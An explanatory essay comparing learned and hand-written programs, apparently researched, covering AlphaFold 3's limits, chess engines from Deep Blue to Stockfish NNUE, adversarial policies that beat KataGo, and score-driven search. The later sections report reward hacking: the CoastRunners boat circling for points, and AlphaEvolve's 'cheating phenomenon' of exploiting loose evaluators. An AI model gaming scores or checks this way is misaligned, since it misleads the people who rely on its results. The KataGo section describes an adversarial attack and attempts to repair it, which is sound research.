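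The team ran the same test on ESMFold, the predecessor of ESMFold2, using the 100 single chains. ESMFold uses a single sequence instead of an MSA. Its predictions changed sharply between 20% and 40% mutation. For one protein at 40% mutation, the TM score between the new and original predictions was 0.293 for ESMFold and 0.753 for AlphaFold 3. ESMFold is more sensitive to mutations, but its new shapes aren't necessarily correct, and it is less accurate than AlphaFold 3 on natural proteins.

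### What the mutation test can show

Feldman and colleagues did not make the mutated proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows what shapes they would take. The number of changes alone doesn't show whether they would keep their original shapes, because related natural proteins can have the same shape with only 15% of their amino acids in common. But evolution removes harmful changes, and this team deliberately chose them. A few proteins might tolerate the lightest mutations, but most would probably not fold at all with 40% of their amino acids replaced in this way.

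If a chain doesn't fold, there is no correct structure for AlphaFold 3 to output. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 to predict the structure most likely to appear in the PDB, and a protein that never folds rarely appears there. The family's usual shape may even be the best prediction by that standard, but it is not evidence that the mutated protein would fold.

The team compared the program's predictions with its earlier ones to measure how much the output changed, not whether it was right. They found a similar trend when they compared the predictions with experimental structures of the unmutated proteins.

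The MSA is a more serious complication. In the main test, the team mutated the protein's own sequence but kept the original MSA, so AlphaFold 3 still received the unmutated sequences of all the related proteins. When the team searched the databases again with the mutated sequences, the predictions changed slightly less than in the main test. The searches probably found the same family, since 60% of the sequence still matches at 40% mutation. Masters and colleagues explain their results the same way, since changing a few amino acids in a binding site hardly affects the search.

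The preprint *AlphaInterp* (Feldman and Skolnick, 2026) examined the role of the MSA in 400 single-chain proteins. With an MSA, AlphaFold 3's predictions still had a TM score of about 0.70 at 40% mutation. Without one, they had already collapsed at 10%. But AlphaFold 3 does badly without an MSA even on unmutated proteins, where removing it lowered the average TM score with the experimental structures from 0.94 to 0.54. The collapse therefore doesn't necessarily show a sensitivity to physics that the MSA suppresses.

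AlphaFold needs surprisingly few related sequences. Accuracy stayed largely intact until Feldman and Skolnick had removed more than 99% of the MSA, which left an average of 47 sequences. In a smaller test on 61 proteins, ten relatives chosen at random brought accuracy close to that of the full MSA. Ten near-copies of the protein barely helped, and sequences from unrelated proteins did not help at all. Near-copies contain few differences, so they provide little information about which positions change together.

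### Proteins with two shapes

Experimenters have tested mutations in fold-switching proteins, which can take two or more quite different shapes. Feldman and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 on 15 of these proteins, aiming the mutations at the places that control the switch. Up to the 40% level, its predictions stayed close to the original fold, with an average TM score of 0.63. These mutations were far heavier than those tested in the laboratory.

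Feldman and Skolnick tested AlphaFold 3 on 46 pairs of proteins that have similar sequences but are known to fold differently in one region. AlphaFold 3 predicted almost the same shape for both versions of that region, with an average difference of only 2.0 Å, and its average error against the experimental structures was 7.35 Å. Removing the MSA raised the error to 10.0 Å, so the failure was not simply due to the MSA obscuring the second fold. *Fold-switching proteins*, a 2025 review, also reports that AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3 and ESMFold do not consistently find both folds. AlphaFold can miss the second fold even when the MSA contains clear evidence of it.

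Other results are more favourable. *Computational and experimental assessment of key interdomain residues controlling the fold‐switch*, a study of the bacterial protein RfaH, cites work in which AlphaFold 2 correctly predicted small local changes caused by single mutations. In a few fold-switching proteins, well-chosen mutations also changed its prediction from one fold to the other.

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Predictions of Mutation-Induced Fold Switching* (Felbinger, Carillo and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test because it compares predictions with measurements of real mutants. Felbinger and colleagues studied two small proteins, GA and GB, whose sequences can be nearly the same even though one folds into three helices and the other into four strands and a helix. They made mutants at three key positions and used nuclear magnetic resonance to measure how much of each mutant was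 in each fold. Some of the methods based on AlphaFold 2 predicted the effects at individual positions, but no method was reliable at every position. Felbinger and colleagues conclude that the successful methods have "some understanding" of the physical effects of mutations. The study is a preprint and covers only one model system.

### An energy function with gaps

These findings are compatible with Roney and Ovchinnikov's. If the MSA chooses the starting shape and the network only improves it locally, a mutated protein with the same relatives will start in the same place and probably end near it. A good energy function should still notice that the sequence no longer suits the shape. In an invented example, a true energy function and a learned one each score two shapes for a natural protein and a damaged version of it:

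| Sequence | Shape | True energy | Learned energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Folded | −10 | −10 |
| Natural | Unfolded | −4 | −4 |
| Damaged | Folded | +3 | −7 |
| Damaged | Unfolded | −4 | −4 |

Both functions rank the natural protein's shapes correctly, so a test like Roney and Ovchinnikov's would not distinguish them. For the damaged protein, the true function ranks the unfolded shape first, but the learned one still ranks the folded shape first. The learned function reflects some of the damage, since the gap between its scores for the two shapes shrinks from 6 to 3.

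The PDB consists almost entirely of proteins that fold, so training gives little information about damaged sequences. This is another case of underspecification. AlphaFold probably learned both some physics and a great deal about which families have which shapes. A natural protein whose sequence matches 60% of a known family nearly always has that family's shape, so a network that relies on this rule will be wrong mainly about sequences that evolution would have eliminated.

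This explanation is not proven. Roney and Ovchinnikov tested AlphaFold 2, and most of the later experiments used AlphaFold 3, which has a different design. Feldman and colleagues do not identify the cause, but list the architecture, the training data and the MSA among the possibilities.

### New ligands for natural proteins

Most users want to know how an untested molecule binds to a natural protein, not to one whose binding site has been filled with phenylalanine. Kim, Correy and colleagues (2025), in *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes*, tested such predictions against 557 unpublished structures from their own drug project. Each structure shows a different ligand bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. They counted a prediction as correct if the ligand's RMSD was under 2 Å.

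AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 were correct about 70% of the time, Boltz-2 52% of the time, and DOCK3.7, a conventional program with a hand-written energy function, 41% of the time. AlphaFold 3 did no worse on ligands unlike those in its training data, which is evidence against it merely recalling known ligands. But the protein itself was not new to the models, since up to 326 of the project's earlier ligands were in public databases before the training cutoffs. Most of the new ligands also belonged to just four chemical groups.

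AlphaFold 3 rarely predicted how the protein Mac1 changes shape around a ligand. It predicted 4 of the 19 cases in which part of the backbone flips and none of the 20 in which a loop opens by about 8 Å. It often placed the ligand correctly even when it got the surrounding protein wrong, which Kim and colleagues see as a sign that the method is partly non-physical.

Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026), in *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, tested Boltz-1x, an earlier version of Boltz-2, on less familiar proteins. GPCRs are receptors in the cell membrane and the targets of many drugs. The team used 253 complexes from GPCR families that had no structures before the training cutoff. Boltz-1x predicted the part of the receptor inside the membrane well, with an average error of 1.44 Å, but its top-ranked ligand position was right in only 37% of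 cases, even with a looser limit of 2.5 Å.

The gap between 70% and 37% is partly due to the programs used, since Boltz-2 also did worse than AlphaFold 3 on Mac1. However, some of the GPCR errors resemble those in the mutation tests. Boltz-1x often placed ligands in the receptor's main pocket even when they actually bind elsewhere on the receptor.

Zhang and colleagues found no clear link between accuracy and similarity to the training data. But they also ran Boltz-2, which had a later cutoff, so its training data could include 73 of the 253 complexes. Most of its improvement over Boltz-1x was in those 73, and it was not significantly better on the other 180.

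### How far the confidence scores warn users

These studies also show what the programs' confidence scores can detect. The table gives some results as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct case scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Question | Program | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the ligand in the right place on Mac1? | AlphaFold 3 | AUC of 0.76 | Kim and colleagues |
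| Is the ligand in the right place on a GPCR? | Boltz-1x | Right in over 75% of cases with an ipTM above 0.95 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Does a molecule bind at all? | AlphaFold 3 | AUC of 0.46 to 0.61 on three proteins | Kim and colleagues |
| Which of five candidates is best? | AlphaFold 3 | Right about 25% of the time (guessing gives 20%) | Feldman and colleagues |
| Has someone badly mutated the protein? | AlphaFold 3 | Average score of 0.73 at 5% mutation and 0.62 at 20% | Feldman and colleagues |
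| Does this region switch folds? | AlphaFold 3 | Average pLDDT of 77.4, compared with 82.3 elsewhere | Feldman and Skolnick |

The scores are most useful for judging where a known ligand sits. On GPCRs, they also helped somewhat in detecting the wrong pocket, because ligands that Boltz-1x wrongly placed in the main pocket consistently had an ipTM below 0.80. But predictions with high scores can still be wrong. All the programs misplaced one Mac1 ligand, even though AlphaFold 3 reported a ligand pLDDT of 86 for it.

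AlphaFold 3's score was not designed to predict whether a molecule binds, and it does so poorly. DOCK3.7 did better on the same three proteins, with AUCs of about 0.71 to 0.79, although it had an advantage because the researchers had used docking to select the molecules.

The poor result for choosing among five candidates is less serious than it sounds, because the candidates are usually very similar. A wrong choice lowers AlphaFold 3's TM score by only about 0.01 on average, though the worst errors in the study lowered it by as much as 0.17.

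Users commonly treat a ranking score above 0.6 as high confidence, but proteins with 20% of their amino acids harmfully replaced still score above that on average. The score falls as the damage increases, but someone who runs only the mutated sequence won't see the drop. Deletions lower the score faster, to 0.60 with 5% of the amino acids missing and 0.48 with 10%.

Feldman and colleagues also argue that confidence partly measures familiarity, because it rises when the older archive contains a similar structure. For single chains, the correlation is 0.39, which accounts for about 15% of the variation. But familiar shapes may also be easier to predict, in which case a well-calibrated confidence score should be higher for them.

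AlphaFold's predictions are therefore most trustworthy for natural proteins with varied relatives and one stable shape, and for ligands that bind at well-studied sites. Users have much less reason to trust predictions for heavily mutated or newly designed sequences, proteins that change shape, or ligands that bind somewhere unusual, even when the confidence score is high.

In those cases, hand-written physics can provide a separate check. Masters and colleagues recommend counting overlapping atoms and running simulations before relying on a prediction. Zhang and colleagues took 84 GPCR complexes in which Boltz-1x had found roughly the right pocket but misplaced the ligand, and redocked the ligands with two physics-based programs. In 45 of them, a correct position was among the top five results. Several of the researchers in the Zhang study work for Schrödinger, which makes both programs.

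## Chess and Go: a learned judgement inside a written program

AlphaFold's training objective rewards agreement with the PDB, which is not quite what its users want, so some of its errors come from the objective and others from the learning. In chess and Go, the rules determine exactly who has won, so a program's losses can't be due to a badly stated goal. Strong programs for both games have two parts, a search through possible moves and an evaluation of the positions it reaches. People write the search, and they can either write the evaluation too or leave it to training.

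### How a chess program chooses a move

If every position has 30 legal moves, looking four moves ahead for each player means considering 30⁸ positions, or about 660 billion. A program therefore has to stop searching well before the end of the game and estimate who is winning.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the 2016 version of Stockfish, a leading open-source program, evaluated positions. Like Samuel's checkers program, it used a weighted sum of measures, including the value of each piece, the square it stood on, how freely it could move, the arrangement of the pawns and the safety of the king. Developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning.

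As in Samuel's program, the search assumes that each player picks the best move available. Suppose White can play A or B. After A, Black has two replies, which the evaluation scores at +0.5 and +0.2 for White. Black will choose the second, so A is worth +0.2. After B, the first reply the program examines scores −1. B is therefore worth at most −1, which is worse than A, so the program can skip Black's other replies. This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning, and it never changes the result of the search.

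Other shortcuts rely on knowledge of chess and can go wrong. In one, the program skips a player's turn and lets the opponent move. If the player's position is still excellent, a real move would presumably have made it even better, so the program stops searching there. This fails when every legal move would worsen the player's position, so people also wrote rules to recognise such cases.

### Deep Blue's 8,000 features

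Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had an unusually large hand-written evaluation. An earlier version had lost to him 4–2 in February 1996. According to *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), the team then decided that the search was good enough and spent most of the time before the rematch on the evaluation. They increased the number of features from about 6,400 to more than 8,000. Some of the new features addressed faults they had seen in the 1996 games and in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

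Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½. Six games are too few to tell how much the new evaluation contributed, especially as the team had also more than doubled the number of chess chips, to 480. In its longer searches during the match, the machine searched an average of 126 million positions per second.

The evaluation was hard to change, even though people had chosen every feature. It was built into the chips, so the team could adjust the weights but could not add a feature without making new chips. The team had already had this problem with Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought 2, whose hardware could not recognise when the two players' bishops were on squares of opposite colours. Endgames with such bishops are often drawn even if one side is ahead. The team added a software patch, which slowed the machine and caused errors where the software and hardware searches met. Campbell and colleagues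 also found it difficult to tune the relative values of so many features.

### AlphaZero's training loop

In December 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and outputs two things: a probability for each legal move, and an expected result between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Silver and colleagues trained it as follows:

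1. Start with random weights.
2. In each position of a game, run a search of 800 simulations. Each simulation follows a line of play until it reaches a position that is new to the search. It favours moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that the search has seldom tried.
3. Have the network evaluate the new position, and use the answer to update the average value of the moves that led there.
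4. Choose a move at random, in proportion to how often the search tried each one.
5. Continue until the game ends, and record the result as −1, 0 or +1.
6. Adjust the weights so that the network's expected result moves towards the real one, and its move probabilities move towards the proportions from the search.
7. Play more games with the new weights.

The search looks ahead, so its choices are usually better than the network's initial predictions. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices, and the next search then starts from better predictions.

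The loss is

(z − v)² − Σ π ln p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the result of the game, v is the result the network expected, π is the share of the search that went to each move, and p is the probability the network gave that move. The last term discourages large weights. Suppose the player to move went on to win, so z = 1, but the network had expected 0.2. The first term is 0.64. If the network gave three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search gave them shares of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the second term is 1.11. It would fall to 0.90, its minimum, if the network's probabilities matched the search's shares.

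Samuel had to fix one measure by hand because his training rewarded only agreement between earlier and later scores. AlphaZero didn't need this because its training compares the evaluation with the actual result of the game. Its developers still wrote the search, the rules of the game and a way of encoding the board that suited the network. They also added random noise to make the search try unusual moves, and counted very long games of chess as draws. They supplied no human games, opening moves or piece values.

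AlphaZero trained on chess for nine hours, over 44 million games, and overtook Stockfish after four hours. It used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate the games and another 64 to adjust the weights. A single chip would have needed about five years to generate them.

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues suggest that this was enough because the network directs the search towards promising moves, and the search averages evaluations instead of always taking the best one. Suppose a player has 100 moves, all truly worth 0, and the network wrongly scores one of them at +1. Taking the best score gives +1, whereas a plain average gives 0.01. AlphaZero's search returns more often to moves that look good, so its average gives them more weight, but isolated errors still tend to cancel out.

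### The matches against Stockfish

AlphaZero won the first match by 28 wins to 0, with 72 draws. According to chess24's summary, critics objected that Stockfish had too little hash memory, which stores positions it has already analysed, and ran on an unusual number of cores. They also objected that the fixed minute per move prevented it from spending longer on difficult positions. In 2018, DeepMind published the results of a longer match under conditions that addressed most of these complaints. The Elo scale in the table measures playing strength, and a lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of 64%, counting a draw as half a win.

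| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per player, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores |
| Stockfish's hash memory | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57% |
| Elo lead implied by the score | 100 | 52 |

AlphaZero's lead was about half as large in the second match, but over 1,000 games it is not due to chance. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* notes that Stockfish also had tables of perfect endgame play this time. AlphaZero still won when Stockfish could use a book of prepared openings. ChessBase's *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* reports that DeepMind also tested AlphaZero against the newer Stockfish 9, and that it published only 210 of the 1,000 games.

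AlphaZero's matches against Stockfish can't show how much of AlphaZero's advantage came from its learned evaluation, because the programs also searched in different ways and ran on different hardware. AlphaZero ran its network on four TPUs, which Stockfish could not use, and DeepMind (2018) acknowledged that such chips are not directly comparable with ordinary hardware.

### Replacing one part of Stockfish

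Stockfish's developers later ran a much cleaner comparison. In August 2020, they added a small neural network that could take over the evaluation of positions, and they kept the hand-written search. Stockfish's *introducing nnue evaluation* expands NNUE as "efficiently updatable neural network". Developers of shogi programs had invented the method. The network is trained on evaluations of millions of positions from moderately deep searches, so it learns to estimate what a search would find without running one.

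The network has to be fast, because the search calls it millions of times per second on an ordinary processor. In a simplified version, each combination of piece and square has its own set of numbers, and the first layer adds up the sets for the pieces on the board. With 32 pieces, that means adding 32 sets, but when a knight moves from g1 to f3, the program only has to subtract the set for a knight on g1 from the previous total and add the set for a knight on f3.

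The developers played the two evaluations against each other, with the same search on the same hardware. In 60,000 fast games, the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a lead of 93 Elo with a margin of error of about 2. In 40,000 somewhat longer games with eight threads, it led by 89 Elo. The network won even though using it typically halves the number of positions the program can search per second, according to *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of Stockfish's documentation.

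The first release with the network, Stockfish 12, won at least ten times as many game pairs against version 11 as it lost. Its developers credit the network and the tuning that went with it. The figure in Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* is the total gain, so the new evaluation probably accounts for most of it but not all.

For three years, the hand-written evaluation stayed in the program in a minor role. By 2023, the documentation put it about 250 Elo behind, which means it would score only about 19% against the network. The developers removed it that July. NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces their reasons:

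- It made up about a quarter of the code, and maintaining it took effort.
- They had hoped it would suggest new inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but it never did.
- The program used it only in positions that one side was clearly winning, where its speed mattered more than its accuracy.

In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing Stockfish's old evaluation lowered the program's rating by about 2 Elo. The developers accepted the loss to make the program simpler. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without the old evaluation, and it used a second, smaller network for the easy positions.

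People could read the reasons behind the old evaluation's score, an advantage that match results don't measure. The network gives a better score but doesn't list reasons for it. In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023), one user objected that the old evaluation's terms corresponded to ideas chess players already use, and that comparing its score with the network's could reveal interesting patterns. He wrote that many grandmasters he knew found this useful.

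Stockfish has continued to improve since then, with versions 17, 18 and 19 each gaining up to about 45 Elo over the previous major version. These gains come from both the written and the learned parts. People still decide what the network receives, and for version 18 they added inputs that show which pieces are under threat. Version 18 is also much better than its predecessor at evaluating fortresses, which are defensive positions that hold a draw against stronger forces. The Stockfish team attributes this to refinements of the search, including a written procedure that corrects the network's evaluations using patterns found during the search. Like AlphaFold 3's ranking penalties, this procedure makes its correction at the output.

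The latest major release, version 19, dropped the smaller network because it did badly in some positions. The training data now consists of hundreds of billions of positions. Stockfish's developers report that a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project based on AlphaZero's method, scored all of them. Most of the program's judgement therefore comes from another learned program, but the developers can still test any change by playing thousands of games, so they can find out whether a new network is better without understanding why.

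### Beating KataGo without playing well

Programmers never managed to write an evaluation for Go that let a program come close to the best human players. Learned evaluations did much better, and AlphaZero's method worked for Go with hardly any changes. KataGo, an open-source program that also learned from self-play, is one of the strongest of this kind.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These programs, called adversarial policies, practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned whatever made it lose. They won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

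The adversary tricks KataGo into serious blunders, though it does not play Go well itself. The best-known trick involves a cyclic group, a chain of stones that closes into a ring. In Go, a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo can misjudge how much danger such a ring is in and fail to defend it in time.

Wang and colleagues report that human experts can learn the method and use it without a computer's help to consistently beat superhuman programs. It also works on other strong Go programs that the adversary was never trained against. The weakness therefore extends beyond one set of starting weights, and probably comes from something these programs share, such as self-play or the type of network.

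KataGo's average results did not reveal this, because an average weights each kind of position by how often it comes up. Suppose a program misjudges a position that arises in one self-play game in 100,000, and loses every game in which it arises. Correcting the fault would raise the program's score by at most 0.001 percentage points. Even 100,000-game tests like Stockfish's could not detect that improvement, because their margin of error is about 1 Elo, or 0.14 percentage points, which is more than a hundred times as large. But an opponent who can steer every game into that position will win nearly every game.

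Self-play makes such gaps likely to last. Both players have the same blind spot, so neither is likely to aim for the position, and training produces few examples of it. This is another case of underspecification, because the rules define the right move in every position but the training games cover only a tiny fraction of them. KataGo's written search applies the rules exactly and will find a capture that is only a few moves away. Further ahead, it depends on the network to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate where they lead, so the network's blind spot can make the search miss the danger too.

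### Attempts to repair it

The obvious repair is adversarial training, which adds games or positions from the attack to the training data so that the network learns from its losses. AlphaFold 3's developers did something similar when they added examples of disordered proteins. KataGo's developers began adversarial training of this kind, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) cites an announcement that KataGo ["should be partially resistant to cyclic groups now."]

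Wang and colleagues found that the core vulnerability persisted even in versions of KataGo adversarially trained against their attack. The new examples teach the network about the attacks they contain, but an attacker can train again against the retrained version and look for positions the examples missed. Nobody was searching in this way for proteins on which AlphaFold's correction fails.

Like AlphaFold 3, KataGo has no separate rule that its developers could rewrite, so they have to train the network on enough examples and then test whether it has learned to judge rings of stones in general. This test is harder to pass than an ordinary match, because a program that resists every known attack may still lose to a new one.

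### What people have read out of AlphaZero

Researchers can't read AlphaZero's evaluation as a list of terms, but they have found familiar ideas in it. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) used a method called probing, which works roughly like this for a concept such as whether a king is safe:

1. Collect many positions and label each one with the value of the concept.
2. Run the network on each position and record the numbers inside it.
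3. Fit a simple formula that predicts the label from those numbers.
4. Check the formula on new positions.

Many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately in this way, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game and was not rewarded for playing like a human. Many became predictable at around the same point in training, when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was also developing rapidly. Silver and colleagues had earlier found that AlphaZero discovered the 12 most common human openings by itself.

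A successful probing formula shows that the network's numbers contain information about a concept, but not that the network uses this information to choose a move. Probing also finds only concepts that somebody thought to label.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not already have. The researchers found features in AlphaZero's games that are absent from human games. They then searched the network for new concepts without using human labels, and used earlier versions of AlphaZero from its training to select complex positions that illustrated them. To test whether people could understand and apply the concepts, they had four of the world's top grandmasters study these positions.

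The researchers also found that AlphaZero and people approach the game differently. AlphaZero is trained to evaluate a position accurately assuming both sides play perfectly, whereas a grandmaster may choose a move because a human opponent will find it hard to answer. The researchers found only some of the concepts in the network, and a single plan may combine several of them.

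## Programs found by searching for a high score

Most tasks, unlike chess and Go, have no rules that decide who has won. People have to make up a score, and the score may leave out something they care about. A search for high scores can then find programs that score well but do the task badly.

### A boat that never finishes the race

In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a video game about racing motorboats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it, although most people understand the goal as finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain that they had assumed the score would reflect how well the boat did in the race.

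After training, the boat drove in circles in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20% higher than human players' and higher than anyone could get by completing the course in the normal way.

The training method was reinforcement learning, in which a program takes actions, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to high rewards. It would have led to the lagoon roughly like this:

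1. At first, the boat moves almost at random. It hardly ever finishes the course, but it sometimes hits a target.
2. Training makes the moves that came before each hit more likely, so the boat hits more targets.
3. Sometimes the boat turns back and hits a target that has reappeared. This scores as much as hitting a new one, so training also makes turning back more likely.
4. Once the boat is circling, any change in timing that produces more hits raises the score, and training reinforces it.
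5. Leaving the lagoon to finish the race would lower the score, and a crash costs nothing unless it reduces the number of hits. Training therefore never pushes the boat back onto the course.

Suppose a race lasts two minutes and each target is worth 10 points. A boat that follows the course and hits 30 targets scores 300. A boat that hits three targets every 10 seconds scores 360.

Developers often reward steps along the way because a program that moves at random may never reach the end and so would have nothing to learn from. DeepMind (2020) notes that such rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that the program earns points for moving forward and loses the same number for moving back. If each 1% of the course is worth one point, moving from 20% to 30% earns 10 points and going back loses 10, so returning to the same place earns nothing overall.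 The targets in CoastRunners added points on every lap and never subtracted any.

OpenAI suggested having the program imitate human players, asking people to rate its behaviour, or inferring a reward from many similar games. Clark and Amodei warned that these methods could fail too. A program trained on racing games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might treat doing so as unimportant in a setting where it matters a great deal.

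### Reward hacking

The boat is a standard example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on an objective in a way its designers did not want. This only required habits that earned points, not a goal of earning them, although the term suggests a deliberate trick.

In reward hacking, the unwanted program scores higher than the wanted one, so better training is more likely to produce it. This differs from underspecification, where the two programs score equally well.

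The score can also be wrong because of a measurement error. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes a 1997 experiment in which a researcher named Feldt used simulated evolution to design a controller for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. Simulated evolution makes many varied copies of a program, keeps the ones that score best, and repeats. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but controllers with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers, because his physics simulator had a fault. When a force was too large for the computer to store, the number rolled over, as a mechanical odometer does after 99,999, so the simulator recorded some enormous forces as zero.

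Trying more candidates makes such faults more likely to affect which program is selected. Suppose one candidate program in 10,000 exploits a scoring error and outscores every genuine solution. A search that tries 100 candidates has about a 1% chance of finding such a program, while a search that tries 100,000 will almost certainly find one and keep it because it has the best score.

### AlphaEvolve

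In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which also works by simulated evolution. Language models, which are learned programs that produce text, write the new versions of the code. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe the process:

1. The user supplies a simple starting program, some advice in plain language, and an evaluator, which is a piece of code that runs a program and gives it a score.
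2. AlphaEvolve selects some of the best-scoring programs so far.
3. A language model reads them and writes changed versions.
4. The evaluator runs and scores the new versions.
5. The best ones join the collection, and the process returns to step 2.

The search changes the code but not the language models' weights. It produces an explicit program that no person wrote and that was not learned in the sense that AlphaFold was.

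One of AlphaEvolve's results concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The usual way to multiply two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, because each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products. In 1969, Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Applying his method twice, to 2×2 blocks and then within them, handles the 4×4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports a method that needs only 48 when the entries are complex numbers, the first improvement on Strassen in this setting in 56 years. The saving grows for larger matrices, because a program can use the method on blocks within blocks. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, it takes about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's, although the number of additions also affects the actual speed.

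AlphaEvolve made 15 successive changes to a program that uses gradient descent to search for ways of multiplying matrices, and the changed program found the method that uses 48 multiplications. Anyone can check that the method is correct by multiplying out the algebra, without knowing how it was found.

Google also used AlphaEvolve to find a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up one calculation in Google's Gemini language model by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures are Google's own measurements.

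Google DeepMind points out that the scheduling rule is readable code, which makes it easier to interpret, debug and predict. The company also required formal checks that a chip's arithmetic circuit would still work correctly after a proposed change.

Readable code can still be hard to understand. For most of their problems, Georgiev and colleagues asked for a program that searches for a mathematical object within a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, rather than one that builds the object directly. They scored each program on the best object it found. This uses language models efficiently, since one slow call to a model can start a search through millions of candidates. They found the resulting search programs difficult to interpret, but they could still study the objects that the programs found.

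### Loose evaluators in mathematics

Gómez-Serrano's team tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result in 23 and matched it in 36, which leaves 8 where it fell short. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert in the right field might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, but his team, who weren't experts in many of the fields, took a day or two.

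Georgiev and colleagues also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the evaluators instead of solving the problem. Some loopholes arose because evaluators checked a condition at a limited number of points. Suppose a function must not be negative between 0 and 3, but the evaluator tests it only at 0, 1, 2 and 3. The function (x − 1)(x − 2) equals 2, 0, 0 and 2 at those points, so it passes, but it equals −0.25 at 1.5. If negative values improve the score, the search will favour functions that are negative between the test points.

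Allowing for rounding errors can create a similar loophole. An evaluator that treats lengths within 0.001 of each other as equal will accept any set of points squeezed into a space 0.001 wide, because the distances between them differ by at most 0.001. In other cases, the set-up relied on a cheap language model, and AlphaEvolve exploited the model's unreliable answers.

Sometimes, however, an indirect score works better than one that measures exactly what one wants. In one problem, the goal was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. Counting the cylinders that touch would be an accurate score, but the count doesn't rise when cylinders move closer without touching. A score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better and faster. Like the boat's targets, it rewarded progress instead of the final result, but the mathematicians could check at the end whether the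 cylinders touched.

For some problems, the team also proved that a result was correct. A Kakeya set is a set of points containing a line in every direction, and mathematicians want to know how small one can be. The team looked for small Kakeya sets in a three-dimensional grid of p³ points, where p is a prime number and the arithmetic wraps around at p. The score was their average size over many large values of p. One of AlphaEvolve's constructions has p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points whenever p leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points.

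Testing a construction on more primes can never show that it works for all of them, so another DeepMind system, Deep Think, wrote proofs for three dimensions. A third system, AlphaProof, translated one of these proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proofs in four dimensions were too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

The advice people gave AlphaEvolve also affected its results. On a related problem, it found only fairly weak constructions until the team told it that a much better size was possible. It then immediately found constructions close to that size, and eventually matched it. It always did much better when the user was an expert in the problem.

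Other users have had similar experiences with evaluators. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a study in algebraic geometry, the researchers kept detailed logs of how each candidate behaved, which helped them notice when a seemingly perfect score came from weak tests or a scoring fault. They conclude that "correctness is inseparable from the specification of the scoring function." *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026, according to Nawalgaria, a Google product manager, so more people will now have to write evaluators.

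### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

An older program can also serve as the specification for a new one. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, a tool for running and packaging JavaScript code, from Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of code in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory largely by hand. Memory management mistakes had caused many leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run.

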